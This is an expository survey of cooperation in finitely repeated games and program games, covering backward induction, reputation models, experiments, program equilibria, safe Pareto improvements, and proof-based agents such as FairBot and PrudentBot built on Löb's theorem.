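Robert Stalnaker went further and built a model in which common knowledge of rationality doesn't lead to the backward-induction outcome. Joseph Halpern explained the disagreement with a three-move game in which Row moves first and third, and Column moves second. Each player gets 2 if Row stops at move 1, 1 if Column stops at move 2, 0 if Row stops at move 3, and 3 if nobody stops. In the backward-induction outcome, both players continue at every move and get 3 each.

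Suppose that Row's strategy is to stop at move 1, although she would continue if play reached move 3. Column knows this at the start. But if Row unexpectedly continued at move 1, Column would no longer be sure what Row would do at move 3. Column might then stop and take 1 to avoid the risk of getting 0. Row knows that Column would stop, so Row does better by stopping first and taking 2. Neither player would make a choice that she knew was worse when she reached that move, and both players know this from the start. They still miss the outcome that gives each of them 3.

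By Aumann's definition, Column is irrational in this example. He judges her choice at move 2 by what she knows at the start, when she is certain that Row would continue at move 3. Stalnaker judges it by what she would know after Row's surprising move. Halpern showed that both theorems are correct, because Aumann and Stalnaker interpret "if play reached this move" differently.

In part, Aumann replies to his critics that common knowledge of rationality at the start of the game needn't survive a departure from the theory, and that he makes no claim about what would happen after one. In *On the Centipede Game* (1998), he also gives a proof that requires rationality only at moves that play reaches. Suppose move 4 is the latest move that play could reach while rationality is common knowledge. At move 3, Row knows that Column will stop next, so she would get 2 by continuing and 3 by stopping. She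 would therefore stop, and play would not reach move 4. The same argument rules out every move after the first. The proof works for the centipede game but not for all games of perfect information.

This proof avoids the question of what Column would believe after a surprise. Binmore's complaint still applies, however, because Row can't judge whether to stop without considering what would happen if she continued. The proof shows that continuing is incompatible with common knowledge of rationality, but it doesn't give Row a reason to stop if she thinks Column would respond by revising her beliefs and continuing too.

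Later work gives Row such a reason by assuming common knowledge of future rationality. Whatever has happened so far, the players remain certain that everyone will be rational from now on. This assumption leads to backward induction without contradiction. It resembles the separability that McClennen rejected, since each player treats every move as the start of a new game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Column might reasonably keep this belief after one surprise, but that the belief becomes harder to accept if the surprises continue.

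### A small chance of a reciprocating player

Kreps and colleagues drop the assumption that both players' rationality is common knowledge. Column assigns probability q to Row being able to play only tit for tat. Otherwise, Row is an ordinary rational player, who may imitate tit for tat for as long as that benefits Row.

If q = 1/2, the ten-round game has an equilibrium in which both players cooperate for eight rounds. A rational Row then defects in rounds 9 and 10, while Column cooperates in round 9 and defects in round 10. By waiting until round 9 to defect, Row gets 2, 3 and 1 in the last three rounds, for a total of 6. If she defected in round 8, she would reveal that she was rational and get 3, 1 and 1, for a total of 5. In round 9, Column can expect 3 from the last two rounds whether she cooperates or defects, so she is willing to cooperate in case Row is playing tit for tat. A rational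 Row gets 20 over the whole game, the same as she would get from ten rounds of mutual cooperation.

Smaller values of q work in longer games. The proof measures payoffs by how far they exceed the 1 a round that mutual defection would give, with n rounds left:

1. If Row defects when tit for tat would have cooperated, both players know that she is rational. Backward induction then applies, and neither gets any more than 1 a round from then on.
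2. Column can cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. This gains her n if Row is playing tit for tat and loses her at most 1 otherwise, so she can expect at least qn − 1. If Column has just defected herself, the corresponding figure is q(n − 1) − 2.
3. A rational Row who plays tit for tat never ends up more than 3 behind Column, so she can count on at least q(n − 1) − 5.
4. If Row defects now, she gains at most 2 and nothing afterwards. If she cooperates, she loses at most 1 now and can still expect at least q(n − 2) − 5 from the remaining rounds. Cooperating is therefore better when q(n − 2) − 6 is more than 2.

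A rational Row thus plays tit for tat as long as more than 2 + 8/q rounds remain. The maximum number of rounds in which either player defects depends on q but not on the length of the game. This result holds for sequential equilibria, in which each player always makes the best choice given her beliefs and updates those beliefs consistently. Neither player defects while more than 3 + 8/q rounds remain if no other sequential equilibrium would make one player better off without making the other worse off. For q = 0.01, this threshold is 803 rounds, so in such an equilibrium the players cooperate for at least the first 9,197 rounds of a 10,000-round game.

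The bound gives no information about a ten-round game, since 3 + 8/q is 11 when q = 1 and larger when q is smaller. The example with q = 1/2 shows that the bound is loose.

Cooperation can survive even if Column knows that Row is rational, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row then plays tit for tat hoping to deceive Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because she benefits too. But both players still defect throughout if the only doubt is about one player's payoffs in a single round and everyone knows that the other would enjoy exploiting a cooperator. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that a small chance of other types of player can support almost any payoffs above the minmax values, so doubt about a player's type explains cooperation only if players have reason to suspect that they face specifically a reciprocator.

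### Near-optimal play and limited memory

In a 1980 analysis of oligopoly, Roy Radner dropped the assumption that players take every opportunity to gain. He used the ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing her strategy. Suppose both players use the grim trigger for T rounds. The best departure is to defect only in the last round, which gains 1 in total, or 1/T per round. Full cooperation is therefore an ε-equilibrium if ε, measured per round, is at least 1/T. In the ten-round game, each player must be willing to forgo an average of 0.1 per round.

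The condition is stricter if strategies must be nearly optimal at every point, with ε measured over the remaining rounds. The players can then cooperate until fewer than 1/ε rounds remain. With ε = 0.1, they cooperate in the first 91 rounds of a 100-round game but only in the first round of a ten-round game. In both versions, the gain that players overlook is 1, the same as they would gain by defecting in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. It seems small only because it is averaged over many rounds.

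In 1985 Abraham Neyman instead restricted players' strategies to finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's move, and the other player's move determines its next state. The grim trigger needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. If each machine must have at least two states but fewer states than the game has rounds, mutual cooperation in every round is an equilibrium.

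To see why, suppose Column uses the grim trigger in the ten-round game and Row's machine can have up to nine states. Row could gain only by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth. As long as both cooperate, her machine receives the same input every round. With only nine states, it must return to an earlier state by round 10, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. Its state in round 10 is therefore one in which it has already cooperated, so it cooperates again. Defecting in round 9 instead would earn Row 3 and then 1, which is no better than the 2 and 2 she would get by cooperating in both rounds, and defecting earlier would make her worse off.

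This case may seem artificial, since a player who can follow a grim trigger can presumably also count ten rounds. Neyman's general theorem allows much larger machines. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium in randomised strategies gives each player an average payoff within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation. In this equilibrium, the players start with a long exchange of moves that each machine has to remember, which leaves it too few states to count the rounds.

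Neyman later dropped a different assumption, that the length of the game is common knowledge. In *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known* (1999), the players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin, and with probability 1 − ε they know it exactly. They may also know that they know it, and so on, for a number of levels proportional to the length of the game. Even then, an exponentially small departure from common knowledge is enough for cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Backward induction needs further levels of knowledge for each additional round, so it can fail to rule out cooperation in the early rounds if a high level is missing.

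### What people do

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had students play for real money. The first player could take 40 cents and leave 10 for the other, or pass, which doubled both amounts and gave the other player the same choice. Each student played up to ten games, never meeting the same opponent twice. Only 37 of the 662 games ended at the first move, and in 23 the players passed at every move. First movers took the money immediately in 7% of the four-move games, 15% of the four-move games with payoffs four times as large, and less than 1% of the six-move games. McKelvey and Palfrey could explain most of this with a reputation model in which about 5% of players are altruists who always pass, and the others sometimes make mistakes.

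Later experiments tested whether people who are better at thinking ahead stop sooner. In *Field Centipedes* (2009), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found that tournament chess players stopped at the first move in 69% of games, and that grandmasters always did. But in *Checkmate* (2011), Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found that chess players almost never stopped at the first move, though many of them solved another game that tests backward induction alone. Those who did well in that game were no more likely to stop early in the centipede game. Skill at backward induction is not enough to make people stop, perhaps because they doubt that their opponents will.

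James Andreoni and John Miller tested the reputation theory directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993). They varied whether subjects could build a reputation within a ten-round game, and told some that they had a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit for tat. The subjects' behavior strongly supported the theory. As they gained experience, these subjects began defecting later, whereas those in a 1986 experiment by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker began defecting earlier.

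Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to explain such conflicts. They reanalysed data on 340 subjects from five experiments, then ran their own with over 200 students, who each played 20 to 30 repeated games. In the earlier data, first-round cooperation was close to zero in two-round games and low in four-round games, but rose with experience in games of eight or ten rounds.

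A longer game might produce more cooperation because people can't reason back that far, but it also makes cooperation worth more. To separate these effects, Embrey and colleagues calculated how confident a player must be that her partner will cooperate conditionally for her to do better by doing the same. In the ten-round dilemma used here, the grim trigger gives Row 20 against another grim trigger and 9 against constant defection. Constant defection gives her 12 against the grim trigger and 10 against constant defection. She should therefore use the trigger if she thinks there is more than a 1/9 chance that Column is using it. With four rounds, the threshold is 1/3. Embrey and colleagues compared a four-round game with an eight-round game whose payoffs made the required confidence the same, and found similar rates of first-round cooperation. This suggests that the value of cooperating mattered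 more than the number of steps of reasoning.

With experience, subjects in all the experiments learned to cooperate conditionally up to some round and defect from then on. If Column plans to defect from round 8, Row gains 1 by defecting from round 7, and Column can then gain 1 by starting in round 6. Once subjects had settled on such strategies, the first defection moved earlier from game to game. But many had at first switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting, and early defections became less common as they stopped. Which effect was larger depended on the payoffs and the length of the game, which explains why earlier experiments seemed to disagree. When Embrey and colleagues simulated much longer experience with a learning model fitted to each subject, cooperation kept declining, but so slowly that a substantial amount could remain where the payoffs favored it.

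## Programs that read each other's source code

A trigger strategy punishes defection in a later round, so it can't help in a game played only once. But if each player could read the other's strategy before either moved, the punishment could come in the same round. People can't read each other's strategies this way, but a computer program's strategy can be read because it is written text.

### Program games

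In a program game, Row and Column each submit a computer program without seeing the other's. Each program receives the other's text as input and produces a move, and the two moves determine the payoffs as usual. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither player could get more by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium*, with software agents that act for their users on the internet in mind.

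Every permitted program must finish and produce a move, whatever it reads. This rules out programs that begin by running each other. Tennenholtz uses a simple programming language without loops, and assigns a very low payoff to anyone who submits a program that doesn't work.

Program games also avoid the circularity of promises that depend on each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. If each shop instead promises to charge $50 less than the price in the other's advertisement, both charge $450. Similarly, a program's move depends on the other program's text and not directly on the other program's move.

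### The identical-copy program

A program can cooperate if the other program's text is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, both copies cooperate and each player gets 2. If Row submits anything else, Column's program finds a difference and defects, so Row gets 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Column is in the same position, so the two copies are in equilibrium.

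The dominance argument for defection fails here because it holds Column's move fixed. Only Column's program is fixed, and its move depends on which program Row submits, so Row can't switch to a program that defects and still have Column's program cooperate.

Conitzer and Oesterheld trace this program to an unpublished paper that Preston McAfee wrote in 1984 and to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard (not the Nigel Howard who placed players at different levels). J. V. Howard replaced the usual assumption that players are rational with the assumption that they can see how their opponents think. A later article with almost the same title as Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* describes Howard's BASIC program, which printed "Same Program" when given a copy of itself and "Different Program" otherwise. Tennenholtz added the definition of equilibrium and a general theorem about what such programs can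 achieve. He based the idea on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read.

To make the comparison, a program needs access to its own text. It can't simply contain a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. In Tennenholtz's language, the computer that runs the game supplies both files, so the program only has to check whether they match. Without that help, a program can rebuild its own text from a part of it. The following instruction shows how:

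Write out these words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out these words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

Applying the instruction to the quoted words produces the whole line, including the quotation marks. A program can likewise store part of its text as data, use the data to rebuild the whole text, and compare the result with the other program's text. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text a quine.

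### Folk theorems without repetition

Tennenholtz's folk theorem extends the idea to any game with finitely many players and moves. Suppose each player has an assigned move, which may be random as long as the players randomise independently, and that these moves give every player at least her minmax value. Then some program equilibrium leads to exactly those moves. The proof constructs a single program for everyone to submit:

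1. The program lists every player's assigned move. For each player, it also lists the moves by which the others can hold her to her minmax value.
2. It compares the other programs with its own text. If one player's program differs, it makes its part of the punishment for that player.
3. If all the programs match, it makes the assigned move for the player who submitted it. It can look up which player this is, so identical texts can produce different moves.
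4. A player who submits something else therefore gets at most her minmax value, which is no more than she was getting before.

In a two-player game, no program equilibrium can give a player less than her minmax value, because she could submit a program that ignores the other player's source code and plays a mixed strategy guaranteeing her that value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this program defects.

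For example, the program might have Column always cooperate and Row cooperate with probability 3/4. Row then gets 2.25 on average and Column 1.5, the same as in the repeated game when Row defected every fourth round. Unlike in the repeated game, the players don't need to be patient, because if Column submitted a different program, Row's program would immediately defect and Column would get at most 1.

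If Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q, Row gets 1 − p + 2q and Column gets 1 − q + 2p. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. In Row's best equilibrium, Column always cooperates and Row cooperates half the time, which gives Row 2.5 and Column 1.

Independent randomisation achieves every possible combination of average payoffs in this dilemma, but not in every game. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which each player can fight or relinquish:

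| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The players would like to toss a coin to decide who fights, which would give each an average of 5. If instead each fights independently with probability p, each gets 10p − 8p² on average, which is at most 3.125 (at p = 5/8). In a repeated game they could take turns, but here they play only once.

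Kalai and colleagues solve this with devices that toss the coin jointly. Each player submits a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. The plan might be that Row fights if the result is below 1/2 and Column fights otherwise. If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3, so Row fights. As long as Column picks her number uniformly at random, every result is equally likely whatever Row picks, so Row can't bias the outcome. If the plans differ, both devices use their fallback moves, which the players choose to hold each other to their minmax values. Here the fallback is to fight, so a player who changes her plan gets at most 2 instead of an average of 5.

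This result, the commitment folk theorem, covers every two-player game with finitely many moves. Any average payoffs the players could reach by randomising together are possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least her minmax value. In a given game, a single collection of devices supports all these equilibria. The commitments are voluntary, so a player can decline to use a device and make any move she likes, and the other player's device can't depend on which move she chooses.

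### What the model assumes

Comparing texts is a fragile way to recognise a cooperator. If both players submit the identical-copy program but Row's contains an extra blank line, both programs defect. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls the program a "poor citizen" because it refuses to cooperate with one that differs only in formatting. The programs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem have the same weakness, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call the resulting equilibria "very brittle".

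The players can avoid a mismatch by agreeing on the exact text beforehand. Cheap talk couldn't produce cooperation in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can help here, because a player who expects the other to submit the agreed text has no reason to submit anything else. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, who have a deal only if both sign the same one. But the players may need different programs for other reasons, as in Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of two charitable funds run by AI systems, each with code specific to the causes it supports. Other kinds of program cooperate with differently written ones by proving what those programs will do or by simulating them.

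The model also assumes that the program a player submits is the one that will act. If Row could secretly replace her program after Column's had read it, she would substitute one that always defects and get 3 instead of 2. Column would foresee this and would not submit a program that might cooperate. Cooperation therefore depends on observable, irreversible commitments. A program game lets each player make one, as Column did in the sequential game by handing the second move to a machine.

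The folk theorems show what players could achieve with such commitments, but not how players could acquire them. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether an outside body would supply the devices or the players would create their own.

The assumption also makes threats easier to use. In a program game, a player can't reconsider, so her program carries out any threat it contains, even one that hurts her too. Tennenholtz's theorem therefore needs no counterpart to subgame perfection, or to the rewards that Fudenberg and Maskin gave to punishers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat is to defect, which a player would be willing to do even without the program. She needs the program to make her promise to cooperate credible.

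### Choosing among equilibria

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when programs can read each other. If Column submits a program that always defects, Row gets at most 1 whatever she submits, so she may as well submit the same program. More generally, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises is also an equilibrium of the program game, with programs that make the same moves and ignore each other's source code.

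The identical-copy program seems a safer choice than one that always defects, because it cooperates only with its own copy. It can do worse only if the other program treats the two texts differently, for instance by cooperating only with programs that always defect. But many texts could support cooperation, and the players may disagree about which to use. Row would most like the text that gives her 2.5 and Column 1, and Column would prefer the reverse. If each submits her favourite, the texts don't match and both get 1. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that players may each choose an equilibrium slightly better for themselves and end up in no equilibrium. They also cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection in program games.

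A shorter list of options can make the choice easier. Kalai and colleagues imagine a divorcing couple in a Prisoner's Dilemma who may each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer always defects, and a flexible one cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Either spouse may also play without a lawyer, in which case the other spouse's lawyer can't tell in advance which move they will make. With the payoffs used here, a spouse who hires a flexible lawyer gets 2 if the other spouse does too, while any other choice gets at most 1. If the other spouse does anything else, hiring a flexible lawyer still does at least as well as the alternatives. Both spouses therefore have good reason to hire one, without having to agree on an exact text. But someone has to draw up the list, and including lawyers who demanded better terms would bring back the disagreement.

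### The race to commit first

So far, the players have submitted their programs simultaneously. If they can choose when to commit, going first may be an advantage. Suppose Row irrevocably submits this program: "If Column's program always cooperates, cooperate with probability 0.55. Otherwise defect." Column reads it before choosing her own. She can get 1.1 by submitting a program that always cooperates and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so she cooperates. Row gets 2.45, more than the 2 she would get if both always cooperated.

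Column could have made the same demand if she had moved first. Each player therefore has a reason to commit early, perhaps before she has thought through the consequences, which creates a commitment race. If both commit before either can read the other's program, each demands full cooperation from a program that doesn't offer it, and both get 1. In a dispute where incompatible demands lead to war, the result could be far worse than mutual defection.

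The argument depends on Column seeing Row's commitment and being willing to adapt to it. If Column had already committed to reject unequal terms, and Row knew this, Row would gain nothing by making her demand. But Column's policy is also an early commitment, and it fails if Row committed without knowing about it or disagrees about which terms are equal. Column may prefer not to look at Row's program, because a threat can't influence a player who hasn't seen it. If Column doesn't look, the two are more likely to commit to incompatible demands.

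### Safe Pareto improvements

One response to this problem is to make clashes less harmful without settling who should give way. An outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it is at least as good for every player. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes to a game that guarantee a Pareto improvement even when the players can't predict how the game will go.

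In their model, each player delegates the game to a representative whose judgement she trusts. She doesn't know what the representatives will do and can't even assign probabilities to it. She can, however, restrict her representative's moves and tell it to value the outcomes differently from the way she does. Let Π(G) be the outcome when the representatives play the original game G, and Π(G′) the outcome when they play under the new instructions. G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if it is certain that

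u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) for every player,

where u is the player's own payoff, whatever payoffs she tells her representative to use. The improvement is strict if there is also some chance that at least one player does better.

Their main example has two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and can send an army or not. A country with an army can invade one without, which gives the invader a payoff of 5 and the other country −5. Sending an army is better whatever the other country does, so by default both representatives send one. If both also demand the desert, they fight a war, and each country gets −3.

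The countries could instead tell their representatives to send no armies, but to treat conflicting demands as if they were worth −3 to each side. In reality, conflicting demands without armies are worth 1 to each. The new game looks the same to the representatives as the part of the original game in which both send armies. If they make the same choices in both, the real payoffs compare as follows:

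| What the representatives choose | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Row demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Column demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country is ever worse off under the new instructions, and both gain 4 if there would have been a war. The countries can know this without knowing how likely their representatives are to make demands. For example, if each representative demands with probability 1/4, as in the game's only symmetric equilibrium, war has a probability of 1/16, and the new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

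The artificial value of −3 keeps the representatives from making more demands just because a clash has become less harmful. If they used the real payoffs without armies, each would get 1 more by demanding, whatever the other did, so both would demand and each country would get 1. Row would then be worse off whenever she would otherwise have got the desert and a payoff of 2.

The safety of the change depends on two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never make strictly dominated moves and would play the same way if those moves were unavailable. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that people sometimes rely on names and context to coordinate, in which case the second assumption could fail. The first could fail if the representatives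 could make further commitments of their own.

Each country must also make its new instructions conditional on the other's. If Row gave up her army unconditionally, Column could keep her own army and invade. A program can include this condition: "If the other program gives the matching instruction, have the representative play without an army. Otherwise demand the desert with an army." Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement is the outcome of some program equilibrium, provided the original game is worth at least the minmax value to each player. The proof again relies on punishing any player who submits a different program.

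Later work relaxes or extends this setting. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) includes commitments that others can verify only after the game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) applies similar reasoning to someone who chooses which game a group will play.

### Programs that renegotiate

Players who do assign probabilities to each other's choices might still reject a safe improvement if they feared it would weaken their bargaining position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask when such players would accept one. They define a safe Pareto improvement as a rule for modifying each player's program. When both players apply the rule, neither can do worse, whatever programs they started with, and at least one must do better for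 some pair of programs.

In their example, two people have software assistants arrange a meeting. They meet only if the assistants choose the same slot:

| | Column: slot 1 | Column: slot 2 | Column: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Row thinks Column's program will probably choose slot 2 unless it reads "always slot 1", in which case it will choose slot 1. Row's best choice is then to submit "always slot 1". If Column holds the corresponding belief about Row, Column submits "always slot 2". Both beliefs are wrong, and they don't meet. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium, in which each player's program is the best response to what she believes, whether or not she is right.

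The players could keep these programs as defaults and add a procedure for renegotiating:

1. Check whether the other program can renegotiate too. If it can't, respond to it as the default program would.
2. If it can, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same Pareto improvement on that outcome, carry it out. Otherwise, keep the default outcome.

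Suppose both programs propose replacing any failure to meet with slot 3. The clash then gives each player 1 instead of 0. If Column's default program would have given way, nothing changes, and Row still gets 3.

Before she submits such a program, Row must be certain that it won't provoke a punishment. That is, if the two programs don't agree on an improvement, Column's program must treat Row's new program as it would have treated her default. Row's default program must likewise not respond differently to Column's program merely because Column's program can renegotiate. Under these conditions, Row gets the same as before if renegotiation fails and at least as much if it succeeds. She therefore has no reason to refuse, and will adopt the procedure if she prefers to renegotiate whenever doing so leaves her no worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that a player would punish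 another's willingness to renegotiate when it makes no difference to her.

The guarantee applies to fixed default programs, but players who expect to renegotiate may choose more aggressive ones. In the scheduling example, when one player insists on her own slot, the other gets 0 by insisting too and 1 by giving way. Once both programs can renegotiate to slot 3, the other player gets 1 either way, so she no longer does worse by insisting. If Column would have given way before but now insists, Row gets 1 instead of 3. Oesterheld and Conitzer's desert example avoids this problem because the representatives still act as if a clash were worth −3.

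The players also have to agree on which improvement to make, and this could bring back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which each program proposes a set of acceptable outcomes instead of one. If the sets overlap, the programs use a shared rule to choose an outcome from the overlap. A program's set can also depend on how the other program chooses its own.

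This procedure can secure each player at least the lowest payoff she gets in any efficient outcome. (An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off.) In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are meetings in slots 1 and 2, so this minimum is 1 for each player. Row can accept slot 1 and also any improvement that gives Column no more than 1. This extra flexibility gives Column nothing above the minimum, so Column has little reason to respond by taking a harder line. If both players are certain that the other won't take a harder line, each can accept these extra outcomes without lowering her expected payoff, and if both do, they avoid getting 0. The players can't count on more than the minimum, because for some beliefs it is rational to refuse any further improvement.

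Renegotiation can therefore limit the damage from a commitment race, but only if both players include it in their programs before they commit. Each program must also recognise that the other can renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a program can check this by comparing the other's text with a template, so it would fail to recognise a program that renegotiates in the same way but has a different structure.

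## Cooperation by proof

A program that compares texts, or checks the other program against a template, recognises only partners written in a particular way. But Row only needs to know Column's move, and it is sometimes possible to prove what a program will do without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that cooperate based on such proofs. Two of these programs can cooperate with each other even if they are written in different programming languages.

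### FairBot

The simplest of these programs, FairBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can be used to reason about programs because numbers can encode programs and proofs, which turns "this program cooperates" into a statement about numbers. For now, we assume FairBot can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer could do.

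If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, FairBot never gets the payoff of 0. It cooperates only if PA proves that the other program cooperates with it, so the other program does cooperate. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable. The identical-copy program is also unexploitable, but FairBot cooperates with many programs that look nothing like it, including CooperateBot, which always cooperates.

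When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. The outcome is less obvious here because Row's FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that Column's will, and Column's cooperates only if it can prove that Row's will. A proof of cooperation would seem to have to contain a proof about a proof about a proof, without end. When Critch and colleagues put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and both programs would defect.

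### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □φ means "PA proves φ", a statement that PA can itself express. Löb's theorem is that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means "if φ is provable, then φ is true". One might expect PA to prove this for every φ, but by Löb's theorem it does so only for statements it can prove anyway. (This is an obstacle for an agent that wants to trust its own proofs or its successor's.) The theorem depends on three facts about provability:

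- If PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ, because checking a proof is a finite calculation.
- PA proves that if □(φ → χ) and □φ hold, then □χ holds.
- PA proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact stated inside PA.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. A program can rebuild its own text from a part of it, and a similar technique works for sentences of arithmetic. For any sentence φ, this technique produces a sentence Ψ that PA proves equivalent to □Ψ → φ. Ψ means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Now suppose PA proves □φ → φ.

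1. Since Ψ implies □Ψ → φ, the first two facts let PA prove □Ψ → □(□Ψ → φ).
2. By the second fact, PA proves □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □φ).
3. By the third fact, PA proves □Ψ → □□Ψ, so it proves □Ψ → □φ.
4. PA also proves □φ → φ, by assumption, so it proves □Ψ → φ.
5. This formula is equivalent to Ψ, so PA proves Ψ.
6. By the first fact, PA then proves □Ψ, and by step 4 it proves φ.

To apply the theorem, let A be "Row's FairBot cooperates" and B be "Column's FairBot cooperates". From the two programs' code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. If PA proved "A and B", it would prove each part separately, so both programs would find their proofs and cooperate. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", so both programs find their proofs and cooperate. The argument does not require the two programs to have the same source code.

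When each player's rule was "do what the other does", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfied the rules. FairBot's rule allows only cooperation, because the same argument fails for defection. That argument would require PA to prove that if mutual defection is provable, then both players defect. But a proof of mutual defection rules out a proof of cooperation only if PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency.

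A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. Each player gets 2, and a player who switches programs can get more only by exploiting the remaining FairBot.

### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, although it could get 3 by defecting. Some readers may think it decent to cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but Barasz and colleagues argue that almost anything whose behaviour doesn't depend on predicting yours could count as a CooperateBot in some game. Their example is the virus in a person with a cold, who would rather stay at home than go out and infect her friends. The virus could have mutated and made her much sicker, but was never likely to. With suitable payoffs it is a CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks she should cooperate with it by going out and spreading it.

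Their second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- PA proves that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the other program defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent.

CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, and it cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

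The extra axiom is necessary for this. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. Proving this defection requires the consistency of PA, since an inconsistent system proves everything. PA can't prove its own consistency, but PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent. Once the second test is passed, the first is circular in the same way as between two FairBots, and Löb's theorem shows that both agents cooperate.

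PrudentBot also needs to check how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose a program checked only whether PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The check then gives the same result for FairBot as for CooperateBot, so the program must treat them alike.

No program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot receives a payoff of 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot receives 1. Barasz and colleagues think an agent is unlikely to meet a TrollBot by chance, but they found no precise sense in which PrudentBot is optimal.

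### Computing the outcome of any pairing

Provability logic, which studies the formal rules that □ obeys, replaces a laborious proof of each outcome with a routine calculation for a class of programs that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what is provable about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler modal agents. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but the identical-copy program isn't, because it can treat two programs differently even if they provably always make the same moves.

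The calculation assigns each program a move at level 0, then at level 1, and so on. The statement □φ counts as true at a level if φ is true at every lower level. At level 0 there are no lower levels, so every □ statement is true. Since a modal agent's move depends only on □ statements, the moves at one level follow from those below, and there is exactly one solution. This table gives the first program's move in several pairings:

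| Pairing | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | cooperate | defect | defect |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | cooperate | defect | defect |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | cooperate | cooperate | defect |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |

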